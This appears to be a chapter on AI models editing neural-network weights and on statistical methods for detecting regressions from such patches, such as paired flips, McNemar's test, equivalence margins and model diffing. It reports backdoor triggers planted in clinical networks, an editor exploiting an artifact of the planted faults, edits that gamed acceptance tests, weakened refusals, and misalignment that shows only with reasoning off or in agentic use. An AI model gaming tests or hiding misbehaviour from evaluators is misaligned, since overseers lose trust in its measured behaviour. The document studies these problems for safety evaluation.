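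Hennara and colleagues also found that suppressing one wrong token tends to promote the next. A model's probabilities must add up to one, so when an edit removes a token with probability p, every other token's probability is divided by 1 − p. Suppose the model gives one wrong opening a probability of 0.60, a second wrong opening 0.25 and the right one 0.15. Removing the first raises the second to 0.625 and the right one to only 0.375. The second wrong opening is now the most likely, but a target test that checks only for the first would count the edit as a success.

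This happened when the model was copying pages of English text. It tended to start its answer with web-page code, and each time Claude suppressed the most likely wrong opening, another replaced it. The edit that worked adjusted the balance among the possible first tokens, and the character error rate fell from 0.67 to 0.36. Kolpona's check for new classes of failure is meant to catch such substitutions.

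### Problems the original model already solved

None of the headline scores shows how many questions the original model answered correctly but the edited model got wrong. In thinking mode, the original Qwen3.5-0.8B had few correct answers to lose, but a gain of 40 points could hide the loss of most of them.

Syed is the only one of these researchers who separately counts the problems an edit repaired and broke relative to the unedited model. On GSM8K, his 139,750-weight edit repaired 605 problems and broke 44, roughly a quarter of the 179 or so that the original had solved. On HumanEval, the programming test, it repaired 14 problems and broke 20 of the about 45 that the original had solved. Both models sampled their answers at random, so some of these problems would also have changed in a second run of the original, and the net loss on HumanEval could easily be chance.

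For Astra's edit, Yang and colleagues looked at problems on which the original model sometimes finished and sometimes looped. They compared the accuracy of attempts that looped before the edit but finished after it with the accuracy of the original model's own finished answers. On MATH-500 the two were about equal, at 97.8% for the edited model and 98.5% for the original. The edited model's answers were 1.7 points less accurate on GSM8K and 5.5 points less accurate on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro.

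The edit changes the model's weights whether thinking is on or off, so the model with thinking off is the most relevant control for many users. In that mode, with shorter limits, Syed found that Astra's edit lowered the MATH-500 score from 41.0% to 37.2%, though the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.07). GSM8K rose from 55.5% to 57.3% and HumanEval from 34.1% to 36.6%. A user who never turns thinking on would gain little from the edit and might lose some accuracy.

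Two benchmarks test more directly whether such editors can leave other behaviour unchanged. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) requires edits that change a small network's behaviour on some inputs and preserve it on all others, for example by making a classifier label one breed of dog as another. Astra passed all 15 cases in which the weights alone determine the right answer, but only 23 of the 43 that depend on how the network treats real data that Astra could not see. *WeightBench* (2026) concludes that models still cannot patch faults precisely enough to avoid "catastrophic collateral damage".

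The reported tests of the edited Qwen models cover mathematics, science, medicine, programming, following instructions and reading documents. They do not measure whether the models still refuse harmful requests, whether they now refuse harmless ones, or how readily they agree with false claims. Astra's edit pushes activations along a fixed direction, as did the JSON vector that weakened refusals, so it may also have changed refusals in ways the mathematics score would not show.

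## Repairs in which the broken cases were counted

Most reports on Astra's mathematics edit gave only the overall gain. Four other studies from November 2026, all using weight-space programming, give more detail about damage from edits. In some, the researchers compared the original and edited networks case by case, and in others they had planted the fault themselves, so they knew what a correct repair was.

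One study edited a language model throughout, and another edited 42 networks, 17 of them language models. A third edited a robot controller that takes written instructions, and a fourth edited some very small networks that screen medical requests. The last two are useful for comparison because their results are easier to judge. A robot either completes its task or does not, and written rules give the right answer to every medical request.

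### Remapping words in a robot controller

Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?*, worked on π0.5, a network with 3.6 billion weights that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot arm's next movements. In simulation, the robot could turn on a stove when told to in familiar words, but when told to "activate the cooking appliances heat source", it picked up a plate.

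GPT-6 Astra repaired such failures in the network's *embedding table*, which stores one vector, or row, for each of 257,152 tokens. The network looks up the row for each token in the instruction and works from those vectors. Astra moved the rows of unfamiliar words towards the rows of words that the robot handled well:

new row = (1 − α) × old row + α × average of the target rows

For "cooker", α was 1 and the only target was "stove", so the two words now have the same vector. For "dairy", α was 0.5 and the targets were "cheese", "milk" and "butter", so half of the old vector remained. Astra changed 65 rows, which hold about 0.004% of the network's weights.

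Zhang and colleagues then ran both versions on 765 held-out instructions. The two *episodes* (attempts at a task) in each pair had the same starting position and random seed.

| Instruction | Episodes | Original succeeded | Edited succeeded | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an edited word | 335 | 249 | 293 | 48 | 4 |
| Contains no edited word | 430 | 411 | 411 | 0 | 0 |

Two further searches started from scratch. One changed 18 rows, which repaired 32 episodes and broke eight. The other changed 20 rows, which repaired 18 episodes and broke five. Again, nothing changed among instructions that lacked an edited word. In an earlier test on 200 instructions, too few to show any of this, the 65-row edit repaired six episodes and broke two, which could easily be chance.

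The result for the 430 unaffected instructions follows from how the network reads its input. Zhang and colleagues write the robot's movements as

a = F(V, E[I], z),

where V is the camera input, I is the list of tokens in the instruction, E[I] is the rows for those tokens, z is random noise, and F is the part of the network that the edit left alone. If I contains none of the edited tokens, E[I] is the same before and after the edit. F, V and z are the same too, so a must be the same. This holds for instructions that nobody has tested, and it does not depend on what the words mean.

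The argument applies to a single fixed input, but an episode is a long series of inputs, and the simulator renders the same scene slightly differently from run to run. In a separate set of 360 episodes without edited words, the two smaller edits each appeared to repair the same episode. Neither edit can have caused that, so some of the changes found by comparing individual cases are unrelated to the patch.

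The argument doesn't cover instructions that contain an edited word, because the new vector applies whatever the surrounding words are. Astra moved the vector for "round" halfway towards "bowl" and the vector for "pull" three quarters of the way towards "open". These changes help when the round object is a bowl and the thing to pull is a drawer, but they also apply to a round plate, or to a mug that the robot should pull closer.

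The instructions in all four broken episodes contained edited words. One was "position both italian espresso makers on the cooking surface", where the edit moved "position" towards "put" and "cooking" towards "stove". Both changes look sensible, and Zhang and colleagues did not test which word caused the failure. The 335 affected instructions all paraphrase tasks from one benchmark, so they are weak evidence about how the robot would respond to the same words outside it.

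Zhang and colleagues also tried two other edits to the same 65 rows. Moving each row the same distance in a random direction repaired 7 episodes and broke 12, so the direction of Astra's changes mattered, though they tried only one set of random directions. Replacing each row completely with its target repaired 43 and broke 10. These counts leave out a few episodes in which the simulator failed.

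Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing which words to pair. The full replacement also relied on Astra's word list. Astra's partial moves broke fewer episodes, perhaps because they kept some of each word's other uses, but the difference between the two edits could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Zhang and colleagues did not compare either edit with a simpler remedy, such as rewriting the instruction before the robot receives it.

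The repair worked because the robot already had the skill. In 13 other searches, Astra looked for edits to help robots with problems such as new camera angles, rearranged objects and failed grasps. It rejected its edits in 12 of those searches, and the gain on held-out tests from the one edit it kept could be due to chance.

### Medical networks with a written protocol

*Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) studied networks with only 433 to 4,801 parameters. Each network took eight numbers describing a request for a radiotherapy plan and routed the request to either automated planning or a specialist. A written protocol of four rules determined the right decision. One rule sends a request to a specialist if its dose limit for the spinal cord is lower than the patient's anatomy allows.

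The researchers used the training data to plant one flaw in each of 18 networks. In 12 of them, one rule had never applied by itself during training, so the network had not learned to use it alone. In three, the training labels had shifted the spinal-cord dose threshold by 3 gray (Gy). The last three had a hidden trigger, so requests that needed a specialist went to automated planning when the tumour-region volume fell within a narrow range.

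Claude Opus 5.5 received the weights and the protocol, but no data or tools. It had to say what was wrong and rewrite the weights. The threshold flaw shows why a complete repair can be so small. Suppose a neuron computes

max(0, w × d/10 + b),

where d is how many Gy the requested limit falls below the lowest achievable dose. If w is 2 and b is −0.6, the neuron's output stays at zero until d passes 3. Changing b to 0 makes it respond as soon as d is positive. Claude repaired the threshold flaws by changing b in one to three neurons.

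Claude identified the flaw in 16 of the 18 networks and repaired all 16, changing a median of three parameters. Because the protocol gives the right answer for any request, Nusrat and Nusrat could generate as many control tests as they liked. In about 420,000 requests, 14 of the 16 repairs broke no correct decisions, one broke two, and one broke 18.

They then ran about 20 million more requests on each repaired network. Only 12 repairs broke no decisions. Two that had previously shown no regressions broke one decision each, and the two with known regressions broke about 3 and 38 decisions per million. An error that occurs once in 20 million requests has about a 2% chance of appearing among 420,000. The two worse repairs made the safer kind of error, sending acceptable requests to a specialist.

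Edits based on a wrong diagnosis did far more damage. In one network with a hidden trigger, Claude ran out of time and, forced to answer, named the wrong flaw. Its edit to a single parameter broke 1,181 correct decisions, all on requests that should have gone to a specialist. In a healthy network, a needless edit to two parameters broke 2,018. As with patches to ordinary programs, the size of an edit did not predict how much damage it did.

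Some repairs also failed when the number format changed. Claude had written weights as large as 20 million into some networks. Many systems run networks in 16-bit arithmetic to save time, and the usual 16-bit format can't represent numbers above 65,504. Every edit that included a weight of 100,000 or more failed in this format. In nearly all of these cases, the network's output became undefined and every request went to automated planning. Testing more requests in the original format could not have revealed this regression.

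Nusrat and Nusrat also repaired the networks by ordinary fine-tuning on 200,000 correctly labelled requests. The table shows the number of broken decisions among about 417,000 test requests. The first row covers only the flaws that Claude had identified.

| Repair | Networks repaired | Parameters changed, of 433 | Correct decisions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's edits | 16 of 16 | 1 to 53 | 0 to 18 (median 0) |
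| Fine-tuning, original training schedule | 18 of 18 | 432 or 433 | 0 to 114 (median 3) |
| Fine-tuning, constant learning rate | 18 of 18 | 378 to 431 | 0 to 2,538 (median 32) |

Fine-tuning with the original training schedule took about three seconds, broke few decisions, and repaired all three trigger networks. Claude had repaired only one of them, but it had no data, while the fine-tuning data included examples of the flaw. Claude's repairs broke slightly fewer decisions, and a specialist can check three changed numbers by hand, which is impossible when almost every number in the network has changed.

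Testing the networks against the protocol was the best way to find the flaws. It took 0.4 seconds to test 18 flawed networks and three healthy ones on about 400,000 requests each. Every flawed network made at least 354 errors, and no healthy one made more than three. Claude cleared only two of five healthy networks without being pressed for an answer. General-purpose language models have no such protocol to test against.

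### Scoring an edit by its gain and its damage

The benchmark IWIBench uses questions with known answers to count broken cases in a language model. Von Csefalvay and colleagues had eight AI models make ten kinds of edits to Gemma 3 4B, with three tasks of each kind. They ran one of the eight at three levels of reasoning effort. The edits included giving a word a new meaning (so that "saffron" means a cube), updating a fact, and making Gemma avoid a word or answer in a different language by default.

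Each task had 64 general control tests, such as sums and exact copying, and others closer to the edit. After an edit to a fact, for instance, the closer controls asked about other facts on the same subject. Only the controls that the original model had passed counted. If b and e are the shares of target tests passed before and after the edit, and r is the share of those controls that the edited model still passes, then

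score = max(0, (e − b) / (1 − b)) × r.

The fraction measures the gain as a share of the room for improvement. GPT-6.1 Sol, at medium effort, raised the number of target tests passed from 104 to 284 out of 551, and the edited models kept 2,222 of 2,288 controls. Treating all the tasks as one gives

gain = (284 − 104) / (551 − 104) = 0.403
retention = 2,222 / 2,288 = 0.971
score = 0.403 × 0.971 = 0.391.

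The published score is 0.460 because the benchmark scores each task separately and weights the ten kinds of edit equally. The table shows five of the ten editors.

| Editor | Target tests passed (104 before) | Controls broken | Controls kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, medium effort | 284 | 66 | 97.1% | 0.460 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 251 | 20 | 99.1% | 0.436 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 225 | 162 | 92.9% | 0.215 |
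| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 115 | 228 | 90.0% | 0.046 |
| GLM 5.3 | 85 | 0 | 100% | 0.014 |

An editor that does nothing keeps every control, because the controls are questions the original model got right. Retention alone would rank such an editor first, but multiplying retention by the gain gives it a score of zero. GLM 5.3 came close to this case, keeping every control and changing the number of target tests passed in only two of the 30 tasks. The other nine editors kept between 90.0% and 99.1% of the controls.

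GLM 5.3 scored above zero even though its edited models passed fewer target tests than the original. The formula counts a loss on one task as zero, so the loss cannot cancel a gain on another.

The formula also penalises regressions only lightly. The 66 broken controls lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score by about 3%, so it still ranked above Astra, which broke only 20. A developer who worried more about regressions than about missed targets might prefer Astra's edits. Up to 1,920 of the 2,288 controls were general questions, leaving at least 368 that were closer to the edits. If all 66 failures were among those 368, GPT-6.1 Sol would have broken 18% of the closer controls while keeping 97.1% of all controls.

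Astra's attempt to update the name of Intel's chief executive shows the kind of damage that the closer controls are meant to detect. The original model answered "Pat Gelsinger". Successive edits produced "Lipman", then "Lip-Lip Ling", then the correct "Lip-Bu Tan". When Astra submitted the edit, it warned that the model might now give wrong answers to questions about Intel's past chief executives.

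Another of Astra's edits, meant to make the model return names in JSON, overfitted to the practice wording. It worked on a practice prompt that began "Identify this person's name". On 64 held-out prompts that began "Extract the person's name", the model found the right name every time but never used JSON.

Astra made all its edits in a single matrix, the embedding table, as it had for the robot. But the locality argument does not carry over, because Gemma uses this table twice. It looks up a row for each token in the prompt, and it also uses the rows to score every token that could come next. If h is the model's final vector, the probability of token j is

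p(j) = exp(Eⱼ · h) / Σₖ exp(Eₖ · h).

The sum includes every row in the table, so changing one row changes the probability of every token at every step, even if the edited word never appears in the prompt. The effect is tiny but not zero when the edited word was very unlikely and remains so. The robot controller outputs movements instead of words, so it uses only the rows for the words in its instruction.

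Another benchmark suggests that it is hard to limit an edit to the right context. In *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?*, Moreira and Lumburovska (2026) asked language models to edit small language models so that they predict one chosen word after another, such as "violin" after "ladder". The score falls if the prediction appears after other words or if the edited model gets worse at ordinary text. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 98.4 out of 100 on this task, but 56.8 when the prediction had to appear only after a particular two-word phrase. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 69.2 to 6.4. A change to one word's row of weights takes effect wherever that word appears, so restricting it to a phrase requires a change elsewhere in the model.

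### Correct fixes that the score rejected

A weak test can also reject a correct fix. In *Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent planted two or three faults in each of 42 public networks with up to 230 million parameters. The faults moved, reordered or changed the signs of existing weights, so an exact repair always existed. The agent designed them so that undoing any single fault would recover less than 20% of the lost performance.

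Nineteen AI models then tried to repair the networks. They had 25 minutes for each and could run it 50 times. Nobody told them that the weights had been changed. The benchmark measures

recovery = (repaired score − damaged score) / (original score − damaged score).

If the original network scores 71%, the damaged one 12% and the repaired one 49%, the repair has recovered 37 of the 59 lost percentage points, or 63%. GPT-6.2 Astra recovered 80% on average and GPT-6.2 Sol 49%. No other model exceeded 38%.

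Thirteen of the 19 models found the faults in at least two thirds of their attempts. But Faro and colleagues used a loose standard, counting a fault as found if the model edited any part of an affected weight matrix or named an affected layer and the right kind of fault. When a model named a layer, a random guess would have been right 41% to 66% of the time.

The most common failure came after this step, when a model edited a damaged weight and then undid the edit. In 85% of these cases, the edit had not raised the score. The two best models kept about half of their edits that did not raise the score, while most of the others kept between a quarter and a third.

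A correct fix can have no effect on the score. Suppose a network sorts pictures into cats, dogs and horses, and two faults each shift its answer one place along that list, with "horse" going back to "cat".

| State of the network | Answer to a picture of a cat | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both faults present | Horse | 0% |
| Either fault undone | Dog | 0% |
| Both faults undone | Cat | 100% |
| Both faults present, output fixed at "cat" | Cat | 33% |

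An engineer who keeps only the edits that raise accuracy will reject the correct fix for either fault and accept the edit that makes the network always answer "cat", which scores 33% if the three animals are equally common. Accuracy also depends on every fault that remains, so it can't show whether the edit itself is right.

Faro and colleagues describe the same problem in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Undoing either of its two faults recovered almost nothing, but refitting the last layer to 50 labelled examples recovered about a third of the lost performance. In program repair, Opad rejected a correct patch for a similar reason.

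An engineer can avoid this mistake by looking at evidence closer to the fault. In one damaged text classifier, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both corrected the first fault, but the score didn't change for either. Fable undid its fix, while Astra kept its own because the repaired layers now resembled the healthy ones, and went on to find the second fault. An engineer can also test promising fixes in combination, since three candidates have only eight combinations. On nine of the networks, Gemini 4 Neon's average recovery rose from 25% to 83% when its time was extended to two hours and it could run each network up to 1,000 times.

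The benchmark also has examples of the opposite mistake. Qwen4 Max, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro often reached 75% recovery on the examples they could see, but almost never kept it on the hidden test. Recovery also does not measure how many individual answers a repair broke.

Planted faults can also be easier to find than real ones. In *Weight-Space Programming for Vision-Language Model Repair*, Aluguvelly (2026) damaged two models that answer questions about images, and GPT-6 Astra tried to repair them. The original weights were 16-bit numbers, but the calculation that planted the faults used 32 bits, so only the damaged weights had extra digits. Astra used those digits to find the damage. When Aluguvelly rounded them away, the damaged models' answers to the test questions did not change, but Astra's repairs mostly stopped working. The average gain fell from 45 points to almost nothing on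 one model and from 17 points to about four on the other. The other two studies with planted faults probably avoid this problem, because Faro and colleagues' faults mostly rearranged existing numbers or changed their signs, and Nusrat and Nusrat introduced theirs through training.

Two of the edits to the rounded models show how a weak acceptance test can accept a poor edit. One edit gained one correct answer about the positions of objects and lost 15 about their colours. The procedure for choosing the final edit considered colour only to break ties. The other edit was to a model that had answered "no" to 94 of 96 yes-or-no questions. Aluguvelly found that Astra had only made "yes" more likely. The model then answered "yes" 62 times and its accuracy rose by eight points, but the planted faults remained.

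## How regressions can be detected

A patch can break as many answers as it repairs. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 control questions correctly, and a patch repairs 30 wrong answers and breaks 30 right ones.

| | Patched model right | Patched model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original model right | 570 | 30 |
| Original model wrong | 30 | 370 |

Accuracy is 60% before and after, although one in 20 of the right answers is now wrong. Only a paired comparison reveals the damage.

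### Negative flips

Researchers call the broken items *negative flips*. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined a rate for them:

negative flip rate = items right before and wrong after / all items.

In the example, this is 3%. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) applied the measure to language software, by analogy with the regression tests that programmers run after changing code. It found that model updates commonly caused regressions. Some later work divides by only the items the old model got right, which gives 5% here, so a reported rate is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator.

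Negative flips also occur when developers compress a model by storing its weights less precisely. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found that compressed models changed many individual answers while their accuracy stayed about the same. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 1,707 published comparisons. In 145 of them, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they answered different questions correctly.

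Some flips happen without any change to the model. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki et al., 2026) explains that rounding errors depend on the hardware and on which requests a computer processes together, so a model can give different answers even with random sampling switched off. An engineer should therefore run the original model twice and count the flips between the two runs. If the patch breaks 30 answers and a rerun of the original model breaks 25, most of the apparent damage is probably noise.

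Asking each question several times helps separate real changes from noise. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 by asking each model the same 2,000 questions ten times. The newer model was 1.6 percentage points more accurate overall. It reliably improved on 11.0% of the questions and reliably got worse on 10.3%, and it did worse in physics. A comparison based on one answer per question missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were not reliable. Cacioli used the same noise threshold for every question, but answers to moderately hard questions vary most between runs, so some of the "reliable" changes may be noise.

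The scoring method must also stay the same before and after the patch. When Singh changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text, one model's GSM8K score rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same outputs.

### McNemar's exact test

McNemar's test (1947) checks whether the difference between the number of items a patch repairs and the number it breaks could be due to chance. It ignores items that the original and patched models both get right or both get wrong. If the patch made no difference to accuracy, each remaining item would be equally likely to be a repair or a breakage.

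The largest edit to the robot controller repaired 48 episodes and broke four. The chance of four or fewer heads in 52 fair tosses is

[C(52,0) + C(52,1) + C(52,2) + C(52,3) + C(52,4)] / 2⁵² = 294,204 / 2⁵² ≈ 6.5 × 10⁻¹¹,

where C(52,k) is the number of ways to choose k tosses out of 52. Doubling this, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives p ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The improvement was almost certainly real.

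An engineer looking only for damage can use a one-sided version of the test, which checks whether breakages outnumber repairs. Kübler and colleagues applied it to a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B whose accuracy had fallen by 0.79 points, and got p = 0.000017. Treating the two scores as independent would have made the loss look like noise. The researchers calculate that when about 10% of items flip, ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

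McNemar's test detects only a net change in accuracy. If a patch fixes 30 test items and breaks 30 others, the test gives p = 1, so the number of broken items matters even when the result is not significant.

A very small p-value doesn't make the broken episodes acceptable. The original controller had succeeded in 249 of the episodes that contained an edited word, and the edit broke four of these, or 1.6%. Four cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the 95% upper bound is about 3.6%.

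### What zero failures can prove

When no control test fails, the true failure rate may still be above zero. If a patch breaks a share p of the answers, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*. For regressions, n should count only the tests that the original model passed, since a patch cannot break an answer that was already wrong.

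| Tests passed, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 430 | 0.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or one in 10,000 |

If the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a service that handles a million requests a day could still have up to 100 failures a day. Rare damage can also occur at a rate well below the bound, as it did in the two clinical repairs that failed only in the larger test.

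The bound applies only to inputs like those in the sample. If an engineer draws 30,000 questions from English conversations, the bound does not cover Korean questions or a prompt that an attacker finds by searching for failures. The conclusion that the robot edit could not affect instructions without an edited word is not limited in this way, because it follows from the structure of the network rather than from the 430 tests.

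The tests must also be independent. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asked most of his questions in six wordings, all written by another language model, and found that similarities between the answers multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. If the variance tripled, 300 prompts would give only as much information as about 100 independent ones, and the bound would be closer to 3% than to 1%.

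### "No significant difference" and a margin for damage

A regression can fail to reach statistical significance mainly because the control set is too small. Suppose a patch breaks six of 200 control answers and repairs two. The net loss is 2 percentage points, and with so few answers it could plausibly be as large as 4.3 points. McNemar's two-sided test nevertheless gives p = 0.29, so a developer might report that the patch caused no significant damage.

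An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The developer states in advance the largest change that would be acceptable, the margin m, and accepts the patch only if the data rule out a larger one. In practice, the 90% confidence interval for the change in accuracy must lie entirely between −m and +m. Singh gives the number of items this requires:

n = (2.49 √d / m)²,

where d is the share of items that flip. The formula assumes that accuracy has not really changed, and it gives an 80% chance of passing. If 6% of items flip, a margin of 2 points needs about 930 items and a margin of 1 point needs about 3,700. Halving the margin always quadruples the number. For compressed models on MMLU, where 14% of items typically flip, Singh calculates that a 2-point margin needs 2,164 items.

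Developers rarely report results against a numerical margin set beforehand. Singh checked 16 public claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none used such a margin.

Safety tests are often too small to detect modest but important regressions. Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only changes in refusal rate of at least 11 to 23 percentage points. If a patch made a model answer one more harmful request in ten, this test would probably miss it.

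A damaging patch can still pass an equivalence test on accuracy. If a patch fixes 30 answers and breaks 30 others on a 1,000-item test, the 90% confidence interval for the change in accuracy is −1.3 to +1.3 points, which is within a 2-point margin. Developers therefore need a separate limit on the share of originally correct answers that the patch breaks. Showing with 95% confidence that this share is below 1% takes about 300 originally correct answers if none break, and about 775 if three do. If the model's answers vary randomly between runs, rerunning the original model shows how many correct answers would have become wrong without the patch.

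### Testing many behaviours at once

If an engineer tests many behaviours after a patch, some will seem to get worse by chance. If the patch does no damage and she runs 20 independent tests at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

*Holm's correction* keeps that chance below 5%. The engineer sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.05/m, 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) applied it to 40 McNemar tests, so the smallest p-value had to be below 0.00125. The robot edit's 48 repairs and four breakages would easily meet that standard. Kolpona gained 16 problems and lost five on one of the Python benchmarks, for which Farazi and colleagues report p = 0.027. That result would not meet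 the standard and is convincing only as a single planned test.

Correcting for multiple tests makes the threshold stricter, so a search for damage misses more real regressions. An engineer can instead skip the correction and retest every apparent regression on new items, which will rule out most of the false ones. Another option is to require the patch to meet its margin in every area. Testing more areas then does not make a harmful patch more likely to pass, because it must still pass in the area it damaged, but it does make a harmless patch more likely to fail.

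### Choosing tests that could fail

Statistical analysis cannot detect a regression in behaviour that no test covers. Control tests close to the patch's target are the most likely to fail, as questions about Microsoft's founding date did after the edit to its founder. Averaging these tests with hundreds of distant ones hides the failures. Distant controls are still necessary because a patch can also affect seemingly unrelated behaviour. For example, steering a model towards JSON output weakened its refusals. Safety controls should also check whether the model has started refusing harmless requests.

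The damage from a patch can also be limited to some settings. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice in which three quarters of the answers were subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on correct advice. Kaplan used questions to test whether the models would seek resources or influence they did not need for their task.

| Setting | Change in acceptable answers (percentage points) | Harmful medical advice |
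|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | −1.2 | 2% |
| Reasoning off | −30.4 | 42% |

With reasoning on, the model met a 3-point margin for the first measure, but the same weights fell far short of it when Kaplan switched reasoning off. These changes came from training, and nobody has shown that regressions from small internal patches can be hidden in the same way. Still, a developer can run the tests in both modes with little extra effort.

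Changing the wording of a test can reveal other regressions. *Alteron* (2026) describes a tool that rewrites labelled examples in ways that predictably affect the correct answer, then checks whether a new version of a text classifier handles them as well as the old one did. Over three updates, it flagged 16 regressions that did not appear in the standard scores. *ReCatcher* (2025) compares code-writing models on the correctness, speed and quality of their programs. It found that merging a code model with a general-purpose one could lower correctness by up to 18%.

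Testing a model on single questions is also a poor substitute for testing it in long conversations and on tasks where it acts on its own. Kaplan cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which further safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of regression tests and rerunning it after every change. The set includes past failures and checks on refusals, privacy and bias. Keeping it fixed makes results comparable over time. But if engineers keep adjusting a patch until it passes, the set is no longer a held-out test. This happened with the refusal edits that did well only on the measures used to select them.

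People who did not make the patch should write some of the tests and keep them private. Kaplan's results show how much the choice of tests can distort a measurement. In a preliminary run, he found that the score for seeking resources fell by about 18 points. Because he had picked this behaviour for its large change, he wrote new questions for it, and on those the score fell by 12 points. The same bias makes a patch's damage look smaller than it is when an engineer picks the patch with the cleanest control results out of many.

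### Searching for failures

Engineers can look for inputs on which the original and patched models differ, instead of waiting for a fixed test to fail. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) describes *regression fuzzing*, which generates such inputs automatically. Like Opad's generated tests for ordinary programs, these inputs often come without a correct answer to check against, so somebody has to judge whether each difference is a repair, a regression or neither.

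Another technique exaggerates the difference between the models. At each step it takes the patched model's score for every possible next token and adds a multiple of the change from the original model's score:

exaggerated score = patched score + α × (patched score − original score).

If a patch has made a bad response slightly more likely, a larger α can make it common enough to find in a few hundred samples. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) points out that as α increases, the text becomes incoherent before some rare behaviours appear. A failure found this way needs checking in the patched model itself, because the exaggerated version is a different model.

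Predicting which ordinary questions a model is likely to start getting wrong after an update would reduce the effort of testing. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to do this for five updates to models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On multiple-choice tests, the questions that the updated model newly got wrong were often ones the old model had answered with low confidence. On one of the programming tests, the old model's confidence predicted regressions little better than chance. Measures of how much the update changed the model's output helped on programming and harder mathematics, but no measure worked best in every case.

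Kübler and colleagues recommend shortening tests by dropping items that are unlikely to flip. They cut a large exam almost in half this way and kept most of the items that mattered for detecting losses from compression. This shortcut is less suited to targeted patches, which may break answers that the original model gave with confidence, as the edit to Microsoft's founder probably did.

Searching for failures can show that a problem exists, but not how often users will encounter it. The rule of three does not apply to a search that finds nothing, because the searcher did not draw the inputs at random. A developer therefore needs both random samples to estimate failure rates and searches to find rare failures.

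### Neuron coverage

Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed an equivalent of code coverage for neural networks in *DeepXplore* (2017):

neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold / all neurons.

Their tool searched for inputs that raised coverage and made several networks trained for the same task disagree. It found thousands of errors in networks for tasks such as driving and malware detection. But because the search also targeted disagreement, its success does not show that coverage itself makes a test suite better.

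In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated test suites to increase neuron coverage. They found that these suites detected fewer defects, contained inputs that were less natural, and pushed the network towards particular answers.

Neither study examined large language models, but coverage is probably a weak guide there too. A neuron that responds to both dates and city names counts as covered after one question about a date, even though a patch to it might damage only answers about cities. Coverage also doesn't measure whether a test checks the right part of the output, a weakness it shares with code coverage. An engineer can still use coverage to notice that no test activates a patched neuron, in which case the tests can't show what the patch does.

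### Comparing the models' internals

*Model diffing* compares a model's weights, activations or output probabilities before and after a change, to find out what changed without knowing in advance which behaviour to test. One tool, the *crosscoder*, learns a single list of features for both models. Barez and colleagues explain that a feature whose activity differs greatly between the two models points to something the change affected, but warn that the learned features may not describe the models faithfully. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that standard crosscoders are not sensitive enough to detect narrow changes, the kind a targeted patch is meant to produce.

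Simpler comparisons can also reveal what a model was fine-tuned to do. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose. The researchers averaged the difference in activations between each model and its original version over the first five tokens of random web text, then translated the average into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words were about cooking, even though the web text was not. An AI agent given such clues was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only question the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. When the training data also included ordinary text, most of the trace disappeared.

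Kocher and colleagues compared output scores instead. At each position in ordinary text, their method lists the tokens whose scores rose most, then counts which tokens appear on these lists most often. It remained informative when the training data included ordinary text. In a model with dozens of planted biases, a single pass that didn't look for any particular bias found words related to more than a third of them but missed the majority.

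In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained models to have a hidden behaviour, then compared methods based on weights, activations and outputs on those same models. Each method missed some changes that another could detect. The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. Some of the apparent findings also appeared in the controls, so they reflected the training in general and not the hidden behaviour.

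Kaplan found a similar problem when he measured activations along a direction associated with seeking power. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice shifted the reading about twice as much as the additional shift from harmful advice, although the correct advice did not make the model behave worse on his tests. However, the reading still revealed the effect of the harmful training when reasoning kept that effect from showing in the model's answers.

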